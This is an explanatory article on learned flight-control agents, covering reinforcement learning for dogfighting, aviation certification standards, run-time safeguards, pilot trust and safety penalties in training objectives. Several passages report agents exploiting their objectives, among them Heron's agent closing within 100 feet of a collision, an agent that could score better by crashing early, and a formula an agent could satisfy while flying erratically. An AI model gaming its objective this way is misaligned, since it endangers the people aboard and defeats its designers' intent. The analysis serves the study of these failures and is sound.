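# Learned flight-control agents: training for safety, run-time safeguards, pilots and certification

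## What is a learned flight-control agent, and how does aviation measure safety?

A learned flight-control agent is a neural network that commands an aircraft. Engineers train the network in a simulator, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score), and then install it on the aircraft's computers. They do not write the rules for flying themselves. Research groups have trained such agents to steady small drones, hold a course, recover a jet trainer from a dangerous attitude and fight other aircraft at close range. Most of this work has stayed in simulation, but a few agents have commanded full-size aircraft with a pilot on board.

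A flight-control system has to fly well, but before a crew or passengers depend on it, somebody also has to show that it will almost never do something disastrous. Aviation has demanding and fairly specific requirements for that evidence. They were developed for equipment whose designers could say what each part was for, so they fit trained networks badly.

### The layers of flight control

Aircraft control has several layers. The lowest layer stabilises the aircraft by moving the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail) many times a second to hold a given attitude, meaning the angles of the nose and wings. The path-following layer works out which attitudes will keep the aircraft on an altitude, heading or route. The layer above that chooses manoeuvres, such as turning back or getting behind another aircraft. The harm a single bad output can do depends largely on which layer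 the agent controls. A bad output in the lowest layer moves the control surfaces directly, whereas a badly chosen turn still passes through the lower layers, which fly it smoothly and often keep it within the aircraft's limits.

Researchers have tried learned agents at every layer. For stabilisation, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a network to bring a drone from a wide range of starting conditions to a chosen roll, pitch and airspeed. They compared it with a PID controller, the standard formula in autopilots, which makes corrections based on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The network settled at the target in more cases and otherwise performed about as well. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*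 (2021) reports field experiments with learned attitude control on drones.

Most work on larger aircraft has been done in simulation. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a detailed aircraft model, and in nine cases out of ten the agents tracked attitude better than a standard learned controller. They also warn that methods that optimize only for performance can produce jittery commands, which make the move to real hardware harder. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, used a real aircraft. They flew a Citation II, a small passenger jet, with a controller that kept learning in flight, which they describe as a world first for this category of aircraft.

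One layer up, *Training Strategies for Reinforcement Learning-based Fixed-Wing UAV Flight Control System* leaves stabilisation to PID controllers and trains an agent to turn altitude and heading errors into roll, pitch and yaw angles. At the top, *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that picks recovery manoeuvres for a simulated jet trainer. Experts judged its manoeuvres better than those of classical methods, but they worked for the company that makes the trainer. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) uses two learned layers, with a combat strategy above a flight controller.

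Most of the evidence from flights with pilots aboard comes from the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a learned controller in a VISTA simulation commands throttle, roll rate and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity), and the aircraft's own control system carries out those commands. Such an agent does not have to keep the F-16 stable, but it can still fly into the ground or another aircraft.

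### Reinforcement learning through one dogfight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software pilots fought one-on-one in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how one such agent, the runner-up PHANG-MAN, was developed.

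The agent receives an *observation* based on its own and its opponent's position, speed and attitude, and on its own control settings. This happens fifty times per simulated second. The simulator supplies the data without the sensor noise that every real aircraft has. The agent responds with an *action*, which consists of aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the F-16's flight control system. The *policy* is the mapping from observation to action. PHANG-MAN has three policies for different phases of a fight, each a network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons, and a fourth network switches between them ten times a second.

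After each action comes a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The contest itself scored only damage, and to do damage an aircraft had to hold its opponent inside a narrow cone between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. A beginner almost never gets there, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added graded rewards, with advice from fighter pilots, for pointing at the opponent and for sitting behind its tail. They also added a penalty for flying low, because an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the match. With $h$ as height in feet, the penalty at each step is

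$$r_{deck} = -4\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

The penalty is about 0.03 points at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 feet and very nearly the full 4 points at 1,200 feet, so it becomes substantial well above the floor. Other terms in the reward can still outweigh it. In the reward for the switching network, a well-aimed shot at good range earns up to 5 points a step. Under these formulas, an agent at 1,100 feet with the opponent in its sights can still gain about one point a step.

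Training does not maximise each reward separately. It maximises the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Pope and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.99. The three flying policies take fifty steps a second, so a penalty one second ahead keeps about 60% of its weight and a penalty ten seconds ahead keeps less than 1%. A distant crash therefore adds little to the sum, which is another reason to penalise low flight before the aircraft hits anything.

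The network starts out flying badly. As it flies, the training algorithm stores its experience and uses it to train a second network, the critic, which predicts the return that will follow a given action. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network) to favour actions with a high predicted return, with a bonus for variety so that the policy keeps exploring. Training each flying policy took up to a month. The agent first fought easy scripted aircraft. Once it won more than half its fights, it also fought earlier versions of itself, a method called *self-play*, so that its opponents improved as it did.

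PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. This is strong evidence of skill in a simulator with perfect information, but much weaker evidence about safety, because during development some opponents still forced the agent to breach the altitude floor a substantial number of times, despite the penalty for doing so.

### One in a billion

Civil aviation measures safety by the probability of failures, and the more severe a failure's effects, the less probable it must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes by their effect and sets a maximum probability for each class.

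| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, passenger distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer be relied on to do their tasks; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
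| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to build up a billion hours. Besides meeting the numerical limit, a design must ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA counts several failures as one unless someone can show that they are independent.

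The figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, giving one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA has kept this figure because service experience has supported it, though it warns that the values are not targets for accident rates. EASA, the European regulator, also plans to apply the standard to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

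These probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate, but not design mistakes. The FAA defines an *error* as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but is not itself one. If a trained network dives at the ground in some rare geometry, it is working exactly as its weights specify, and it will dive again whenever that geometry recurs. Spare copies, the usual protection against broken parts, don't help, because three computers with the same weights will make the same mistake together.

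### The chain from requirement to code

Engineers can catch design errors in simple equipment by testing everything it does. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, which have too many states to list or test. Its alternative is *development assurance*, which is planned work throughout a project to find and correct errors. This work is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

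The main standard for software is DO-178C, which the FAA recognises in *AC 20-115D*. It specifies objectives, the activities that meet them and the evidence required to show this. Its design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A. Developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and have a test for every requirement.

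In a conventional autopilot, a written requirement would set an altitude floor by forbidding flight below 1,000 feet, a programmer would write a comparison to enforce it, and a tester would fly that case to check it. An inspector could find the line of code and ask why it is there. In PHANG-MAN, the floor appears in the reward, which the engineers use only during training. The aircraft carries a set of weights. Each quantity in the observation enters a flying policy through 12,288 of these weights, one per hidden neuron. Nobody chose their values or could say which ones keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

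Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification requires developers to connect what software does to documented requirements, while a learned model's outputs depend on relationships it picked up in training. Retraining makes certification harder still because it can change weights throughout the network, and evidence about the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

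One might object that a PID controller also runs on tuned numbers. It does, but it has three of them per loop, each with a known meaning, and engineers have decades of theory for predicting what happens when one changes. Nor does the whole chain fail for a network. Engineers can trace the program that multiplies the weights in the ordinary way, and they can write requirements for the agent as a whole and test them. The missing link lies in between, from a requirement to the particular numbers that are supposed to satisfy it. (EASA's proposed substitute, *learning assurance*, asks for documented evidence about how developers built and trained the model.)

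Two aircraft carrying the same trained network may behave differently if their processors differ. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different graphics processors and found that the outputs differed by about one part in a million. The networks ran at fifty steps a second, and the differences grew until some wins became losses. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the processors rounded numbers differently, and they trained the networks on rounded values to make the results consistent across processors.

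### Where safety can go

If nobody can tell from an agent's weights whether it is safe, its safety has to come from something an engineer can specify and check. There are three candidates. Engineers can build safety into the training objective through rewards and penalties, such as the penalty for low flight. They can add run-time assurance, a separate system that monitors the aircraft in flight and changes or replaces unsafe commands. Or they can rely on a pilot to take over.

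A project can combine training for safety, run-time safeguards and a pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed flight test, "Have Leash", in which a learned agent would bring one aircraft into formation with another flown by a human. The test's designers would train the agent with soft constraints, which are desirable but not required. A run-time system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area, and a safety pilot on board would be the last line of defence.

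The plan assigns the firm limits to the run-time system and only the desirable ones to training. That is a natural division if trained behaviour is hard to certify, but it leaves open how much safety should depend on training and how much on the safeguards around the agent. An agent that constantly pushes against its safeguard may be unpleasant to fly with, or may leave the safeguard and the pilot too little time to act.

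## What counts as a safe agent when a pilot is on board?

To be safe with a pilot on board, an agent must do more than avoid the ground and other aircraft. A sudden hard turn can make the pilot pass out, and an unexpected turn can make the pilot of a nearby aircraft swerve into danger. Engineers need to define all the safety requirements before they can divide them between training and run-time safeguards.

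What counts as a safe agent depends on where the people are. In the X-62A, a safety pilot sits in the aircraft that the agent flies. The US Air Force also wants pilots to fly alongside drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts the planned fleet at more than a thousand within a decade. The pilot at risk from one of these drones is in another aircraft and cannot take over its controls. On an airliner, passengers would also be at risk, and only the crew could take over.

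| Demand | Pilot in the same cockpit | Pilot in a nearby aircraft | Civil crew with passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Clear of all other traffic | Clear of that pilot's aircraft and its jet wash | Clear of traffic by the margins air traffic control uses |
| Minimum altitude | High enough for the pilot to take over and recover | High enough that the other pilot can break away downwards | The published minimum for the route or approach |
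| g-load and its onset | What a trained, strapped-in pilot can bear | What the other pilot must pull to keep clear | What a standing passenger can bear |
| Smoothness | The pilot can read displays and do other work | Steady closing speed | No injuries or alarm in the cabin |
| Predictability | The pilot can brace before a manoeuvre | The other pilot can tell where the aircraft is going | The crew can tell what the aircraft will do next |
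| Handover | Control returns at once, in a state the pilot can fly | The other pilot knows who is flying | Both crew members know who has control |
| Limits the pilot sets | Test area, altitude floor, an order to stop | Formation position, an order to stop | The altitude, speed and route the crew enters |

Of these demands, g-load has the best-known human limits. A relaxed person without special equipment begins to lose vision at roughly 4 g, because too little blood reaches the eyes, and passes out a little above that. A trained fighter pilot who wears an inflatable suit and tenses the legs and abdomen can bear about 9 g for a short time. The body needs several seconds to raise its blood pressure, so it can't keep up with a load that builds faster than about 1 g a second, and a pilot who has not tensed in time may pass out without first noticing any dimming of sight. These figures vary a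 good deal between people. No single number separates safe turns from unsafe ones, because a fighter pilot who can prepare for a 7 g turn when expecting it may lose consciousness when it comes without warning.

Passengers wear no g-suits and get no warning before an agent's corrections, and some are out of their seats. The FAA already classes passenger distress and injuries as a major safety effect. An agent whose corrections regularly threw people about the cabin would exceed the allowed frequency for that class, even if it never came close to crashing.

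### AlphaDogfight: an objective with nobody aboard

These demands mattered little in the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. The contest was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme meant to build pilots' trust in combat automation. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", flew with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. He had watched the agent's earlier fights and tried to evade its opening attack, but he never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the Air Force colonel who ran the contest, attributes the win to the agent's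 superior aiming and decision-making.

The main tactic of Heron's agent was to turn straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fire as the two aircraft closed, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In its fights with other agents, it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times.

Human pilots are not allowed to practise like this. Air forces set training rules for mock combat, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), in force at the time of the contest, made compliance mandatory. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The U.S. Air Force (1998) had already clarified a 500-foot minimum attack range for air-to-air training in a supplement for its Pacific units. The rule against facing off can hardly forbid every head-on start, because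 the X-62A later flew head-to-head engagements against a piloted F-16. Heron's tactic was a problem because the agent kept its nose on the other aircraft and kept coming.

The rules prevent collisions in training, but they also protect pilots in combat. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. So treating the fight as real combat does not fully excuse the agent's tactic.

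A rough calculation shows why the tactic worked and how much the 500-foot rule would have changed. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet a second. They spend a little under two seconds in the contest's gun range of 500 to 3,000 feet and meet about 0.4 seconds after the range falls to 500 feet. An agent that keeps aiming until its last useful shot has only those 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision. If the opponent holds its course, an agent pulling 8 g would have to start turning away at about 2,700 feet to leave 500 feet between the aircraft, which would give up nearly nine-tenths of the range in which the gun scores.

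Training rules would therefore have ruled out most of Heron's winning attack. A safeguard added afterwards to enforce the 500-foot rule would have had to overrule the agent in almost every fight, and the agent might not have fought well under it. The agent had learned what its objective rewarded, and that objective didn't account for a human whom a near miss could frighten or a hard turn could injure. It didn't fully protect the aircraft either. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme's simulations at first had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. The team added them before live flights.

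### Have Leash: from accident to requirement

Hobbs and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory listed the dangers of the Have Leash formation flight before anyone built the system. The agent would fly the "wingman", either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board. A pilot would fly the "lead" through pre-planned manoeuvres, in daylight and good weather, over the test range at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

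The method, *systems-theoretic process analysis*, builds on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's account of how accidents happen. Older hazard analyses concentrate on parts that break, but it also covers design errors, human decisions and parts that each work properly but interact badly. This makes it suitable for trained networks.

The analysts first list the accidents, meaning any loss that the people responsible would find unacceptable. They then list the hazards that could lead to those accidents and turn each hazard into a safety constraint. Next they draw a diagram of every controller, human or machine, and the signals that pass between them. There are seventeen inside the Have Leash wingman alone. For each signal, they ask whether it could be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, to fail to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to keep it up for too long or too short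 a time. Each yes identifies an *unsafe control action*. The analysts work out how it could come about and write a requirement to prevent it.

Have Leash has five accidents and six hazards. One chain that concerns the pilot directly runs as follows:

- **Accident:** a person dies or suffers an injury.
- **Hazard:** the aircraft makes an excessively aggressive manoeuvre, which harms the safety pilot or exceeds structural limits.
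- **Constraint:** the aircraft shall not make such a manoeuvre.
- **Unsafe command:** the agent sends the run-time system a command that would harm the pilot, perhaps because its training took no account of safety.
- **Requirement:** engineers shall train the agent with penalties for breaking soft constraints and the aircraft's protective limits, "and/or" keep a run-time system working during training.

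The "and/or" leaves open whether penalties would be enough, or whether the agent should also train alongside its safeguard.

A safeguard can also injure the pilot. It might, for example, avoid a collision with a turn that makes the pilot lose consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues took this concern from the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, whose recoveries must not harm the pilot, the aircraft or its components. They require the run-time system's manoeuvres to stay within the aircraft's structural limits, its flight envelope and the pilot's physiological limits, but they don't specify a g limit for the pilot. If the system is ultimately intended for an uncrewed aircraft, the physiological limit applies only during flight tests with a pilot on board, so a manoeuvre that is unsafe in the test aircraft may be acceptable in the drone.

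### Hard and soft constraints

Hard constraints are the limits the system must enforce. Hobbs and colleagues define the most important one, the separation distance, only as a symbol and leave its value to the designers, but they give numbers for the soft constraints.

| Limit | Value | Who keeps the aircraft within it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard:** distance from the lead | At least a set minimum, measured in three dimensions | Run-time system, backed by the safety pilot |
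| **Hard:** test area | Inside the boundary the crew enters | Run-time system, backed by the safety pilot |
| **Hard:** angle of attack, airspeed, load factor, roll rate and similar quantities | The test aircraft's own limits, which differ between the X-62A and the Learjet | A separate envelope monitor, which gives control to the safety pilot |
| **Hard:** altitude | Between a minimum and maximum set before the flight | The test plan |
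| **Soft:** position behind the lead | Within 500 feet: nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail | Reward in training, then the safety pilot |
| **Soft:** height | Within 500 feet: at or below the lead's altitude | Reward in training, then the safety pilot |
| **Soft:** smoothness | Between 100 and 300 feet: closing at less than 10 feet a second | Reward in training, then the safety pilot |
| **Soft:** jet wash | At least 50 feet from the lead's path over the last 60 seconds | Reward in training, then the safety pilot |

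The "within 500 feet" distances are horizontal. At the permitted closing speed, the wingman needs at least 20 seconds to move from 300 feet to 100.

Constraints are made soft mainly because the harm from a breach depends on how long it lasts. Passing quickly through the lead's jet wash may do no harm, but staying there can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. Losing sight of the lead for a few seconds can also be acceptable. Banning every breach would rule out a lot of harmless flying, so the designers penalise breaches in training and let the safety pilot judge those that still occur. The penalties should also cover the envelope monitor's limits, because the monitor ends the test whenever the agent crosses one.

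The run-time system replaces a dangerous command with the closest safe one, but it does not account for jet wash and could steer the aircraft into it while avoiding the lead aircraft. Under the requirements, the safety pilot must know that the system does not protect against breaches of soft constraints.

This division has a weakness: the human backup for the most important hard limit, on collision, depends on soft constraints that only the agent's training encourages. The safety pilot has to see the lead to back up the run-time system, and two of the soft constraints, on position and height, exist largely to keep the lead in view. If the agent drifts above the lead, the pilot becomes a less effective safeguard, possibly some time before any hard limit is at risk. Hobbs and colleagues require the pilot to intervene when the lead has been out of sight long enough for a collision to become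 possible. They also ask how hard it would be to build the soft constraints into the run-time system, but they don't answer the question.

For handover, the safety pilot's control signal should always be available in parallel with the agent's, over two to four redundant paths. If the switch between them has a fault, or the run-time system stops sending signals, control should default to the pilot. The displays must show whether the run-time system is active, intervening or off, because a pilot who sees the wrong status may not realise they need to take control. The crew can also change the boundary of the test area in flight. They should do so while the safety pilot has control, and the interface must first check that the aircraft is far enough inside the new boundary to stay there.

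The laboratory had not yet flown this experiment, and the analysts call their detailed requirements early research. The experiment involves two aircraft, with a cooperative lead and no enemy. Within those limits, the requirements are unusually concrete about what a pilot should be able to expect from a learned agent.

### Keeping every rule and still being unsafe

An agent could meet every condition in the table and still be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe an agent that "technically stays within safe boundaries but still imparts physiological stress" and leaves the safety pilot unable to react properly. They propose that pilots check their health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect that they are impaired. This seems a rather weak safeguard, because pilots would have to recognise their impairment just after the manoeuvre has affected their judgement.

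The pilot of the other aircraft has a different problem, which is that the wingman can move unexpectedly without breaking a rule. Suppose the wingman is 400 feet behind the lead, 100 feet below it and on its left, and slides quickly across to the right. This is within the rules because the wingman stays behind the lead's tail and below its altitude, passes well under the jet wash, and is at a distance where the limit on closing speed does not apply. But the lead pilot, who may not be able to see the wingman, still thinks it is on the left, and turns right and descends. The run-time system may well prevent a collision, but only with an abrupt escape, and neither pilot would call the episode safe.

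Have Leash avoids this by having the lead fly a pre-planned manoeuvre with little deviation, which makes the human predictable to the machine. The analysis covers the machine's predictability to the human only by listing, as a possible cause of accidents, that the wingman "maneuvers in a manner unexpected by flight lead". Hobbs and colleagues link this cause to violations of separation, departures from the permitted airspace and excessively aggressive manoeuvres, but no constraint in the table limits how unexpected the wingman's manoeuvres can be.

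Engineers could write a new rule for each new surprise, such as a limit on sideways speed at 400 feet or a cap on how fast the g-load may build. Some of these rules are worth adding, but a rule's formula can easily miss what the rule is meant to prevent. Under the smoothness constraint as worded, the wingman must avoid abrupt high-g turns, accelerations and climbs towards the lead. The formula measures only the two aircraft's relative horizontal speed. An agent could jerk its nose up and down throughout the approach and still score perfectly, as long as it closed slowly and stayed below the lead.

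Predictability is harder to test than separation, which instruments can measure, because it depends on what a particular pilot expects, and that changes with training and experience. A pilot who has flown fifty sorties with an agent may expect a turn that would startle a newcomer. The flight path alone cannot show whether a manoeuvre was predictable, so a test has to include pilots, for instance by asking them where the aircraft will be in three seconds and comparing their answers with what happens. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports DARPA's claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. "Norms" describes what pilots rely on better than "rules" does, but norms are also harder to check.

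Safety still depends heavily on explicit rules. A 500-foot limit makes both pilots more predictable, because each can count on the other to turn away. But the limit isn't enough to prevent all collisions, even between human pilots. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Air & Space Forces Magazine of dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

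Another approach is to tell the pilot what the agent is about to do. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality fighter cockpit built by SoarTech, a company that worked on trust for ACE. A symbol in the pilot's helmet display showed the direction and strength of the agent's next manoeuvre some seconds ahead. A voice also gave a warning if the expected g-load passed a threshold, which would give the pilot time to brace. The voice warning was not fully working when pilots tried the cockpit, and the team expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel the g-load.

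The forecast may be hard to produce. Taylor reports that the dogfighting agents reassessed the situation often several times a second, and that the display had to slow these changes down to a rate people can follow. An agent like PHANG-MAN, which turns each observation directly into a control movement, has no stored plan to display. Software would have to simulate the agent several seconds ahead, based on a guess about what the opponent would do, and if the guess was wrong, the pilot would brace for the wrong turn.

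### Measuring pilots' trust

Since safety partly depends on what pilots expect, several groups have tried to measure how much pilots trust these agents. Gen. Mark Kelly, former head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist drone wingmen unless completely satisfied that the drones were safe to fly with. Pilots who trust an agent too little take over when it is doing well, but more trust is not always better, because pilots who trust it too much stop watching it.

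Taylor uses a definition by the researchers Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities. $P_{auto}$ is the chance that the agent will do the task successfully, $P_{man}$ is the chance that the pilot would, and $P_{trust}$ is the pilot's own estimate of $P_{auto}$. Then

$$\text{overtrust: } P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto} \qquad\qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{trust} < P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

Suppose a pilot succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. If the pilot believes the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the pilot will leave the task to the worse performer, which is overtrust. If the pilot believes the agent succeeds 60% of the time, that is also wrong, but the pilot will correctly keep the task, so the definition does not count the error as a fault.

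Asking pilots how much they trust an agent gives an answer only after the flight, so ACE's researchers looked for signs of trust in the pilots' behaviour. In the approach Javorsek describes, the pilot does a second job, such as commanding a mission, while the agent fights, and researchers track where the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the agent will spend more time on the mission and less on checking the flying. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* names Collins Aerospace, the University of Iowa and Raytheon as SoarTech's partners in the first phase of this research.

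*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the idea in real aircraft by researchers from Iowa and Collins. Nine pilots flew nine short combat scenarios, managing a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and compared them with conventional questionnaires. They identified three possible signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working.

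The study had only nine pilots, but the flights were live, and earlier studies had mostly asked for opinions afterwards and had not looked at dogfights. The larger limitation, which Highland and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. A pilot who rarely looks up from the mission task might have good reason to rely on the agent or might be complacent, and the eye tracker records the same thing in both cases.

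*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, designed to change pilots' attention as well as measure it. Participants did other combat tasks during live combat manoeuvres in which agents only appeared to control the aircraft. When a system guided how they divided their attention, they performed better, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload than without it. The rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. Because the agents were not really in control, the experiment cannot show how pilots respond to the unusual behaviour of a trained network.

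To tell good trust from bad, researchers need $P_{auto}$, the agent's real reliability, which nobody knows. They can estimate it from simulations for common events such as winning a dogfight. SoarTech's cockpit showed the pilot an estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, but even this was hard to compute well enough to be useful. For rare events such as a dive at the ground, there may be no examples to count. Javorsek suggests measuring flight hours per disengagement, adapted from the distance self-driving cars travel between human interventions. He also notes that proving a car as trustworthy as a human driver would take an estimated 275 million miles, while the Air Force had one or two suitable test aircraft.

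Pilots flying alongside drones have to judge several agents at once. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports a simulator experiment in which experienced fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one to make a strike. When one drone was unreliable, the pilots' trust in the others did not fall significantly. Keeping that trust is sensible if the fault is a bad sensor on one aircraft. But if all four drones carry the same trained network, a strange manoeuvre by one suggests that the others might do the same, and the pilots should trust the whole group less.

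## How is safety written into a training objective?

The Have Leash requirements leave open whether penalties in training would be enough to keep an agent safe. To train an agent to follow a rule such as "stay above 1,000 feet", engineers first have to turn the rule into a number that changes with how the agent flies. They can subtract points for each breach, cap the average amount of breaching, give the worst flights extra weight, or have the agent learn which situations it can no longer recover from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes between limits on the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, limits on its probability, and limits that apply to every state. Minimum separation and minimum altitude apply to every state, but the most common training methods limit only an expected amount, and much of the research aims to bring training closer to limits that hold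 in every state.

### Penalties and early termination

The simplest method is *reward shaping*, which adds guiding terms to the reward, such as PHANG-MAN's graded points for aiming and its penalty for low flight. The hard part is choosing each term's size relative to the others.

Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent at Turkish Aerospace to steer a simulated jet trainer away from terrain. The agent loses 250 points for hitting the ground or for exceeding 2 g of negative load, which lifts a pilot out of the seat, and it gains 250 points for a perfect performance. It earns points for level flight only when it detects no terrain within the next ten seconds of its path, so it isn't rewarded for flying level toward a hillside. Experts from the company approved of the agent's recoveries, but the paper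 gives no crash rate, and the work was done only in simulation.

Many projects also end a training flight as soon as the aircraft breaks a limit. In *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, Koopman and Zammit-Mangion trained an agent on a simulated Airbus A320. They stopped a flight if the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed, sank below 500 feet or reached an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) above 30 degrees. Above a critical angle of attack, the wing stalls and loses lift. If an agent collects points at every step, it misses the points it would have earned later when a flight is stopped, so it learns to stay within the limits. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses a similar rule when a simulated F-18 leaves its flight envelope.

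With negative rewards, the rule can backfire. Gavra and van Kampen score their agent by its tracking error, which costs it up to one point a step. An agent that flew badly could improve its total by crashing early. They therefore add a penalty at the end of a shortened flight:

$$r_T = -20\,\frac{T_{max}-T}{\Delta t}$$

Here $T$ is the time of the crash, $T_{max}$ is the full length of the flight (20 seconds) and $\Delta t$ is the length of one step. The agent loses 20 points for every step a crash cuts off, but at most one point for flying a step badly, so it never gets a better score by crashing. However, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the crash moves towards the end of the flight.

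Early termination also leaves a gap in the agent's experience. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a simulated walking robot whose training runs normally ended when its torso dropped too low. When researchers removed that rule and rewarded new ways of moving, the robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips. The rule had ended runs before this behaviour could appear. If a real A320 reaches an angle of attack of 30 degrees, the flight continues, but an agent whose training flights all stopped there has had no practice in what to do next.

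Combining several penalties may still not make an agent safe. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone had to reach a hover point that moved every five seconds, among obstacles that sometimes flew straight at it. The agent lost points for entering the safety margin around an obstacle, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for colliding. In simulation, the agent sacrificed safety for a higher return. Another method, with no penalty weight, earned a similar return with few violations, and its policy later avoided obstacles on a real drone. The paper acknowledges that more careful tuning might have made the penalised agent safer.

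### The price of a one-in-a-billion risk

A small calculation shows what a penalty can and can't achieve. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a tighter turn near the altitude floor and pays a penalty $C$ if it breaks the floor. If the tighter turn breaks the floor with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$1 - pC,$$

which is positive whenever $p < 1/C$. With $C = 1{,}000$, the agent does best by taking every turn that has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the floor. An agent that behaves like this has learned its objective perfectly.

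The same arithmetic applies to the Turkish Aerospace penalty. For an improvement worth 2.5 points, or 1% of a perfect score, an agent should accept up to a 1% risk of hitting the ground. (The acceptable risk is lower if a crash also costs the agent the points it would have earned later.)

To keep the risk below one in a billion, $C$ has to be a billion. The FAA's limit on catastrophic failures applies to each flight hour, so an agent that made sixty such turns an hour would need a penalty of 60 billion. Discounting raises the figure further. If the breach came ten seconds after the decision that caused it, PHANG-MAN's settings would shrink the penalty to less than 1% of its size, and $C$ would have to be about 150 times larger.

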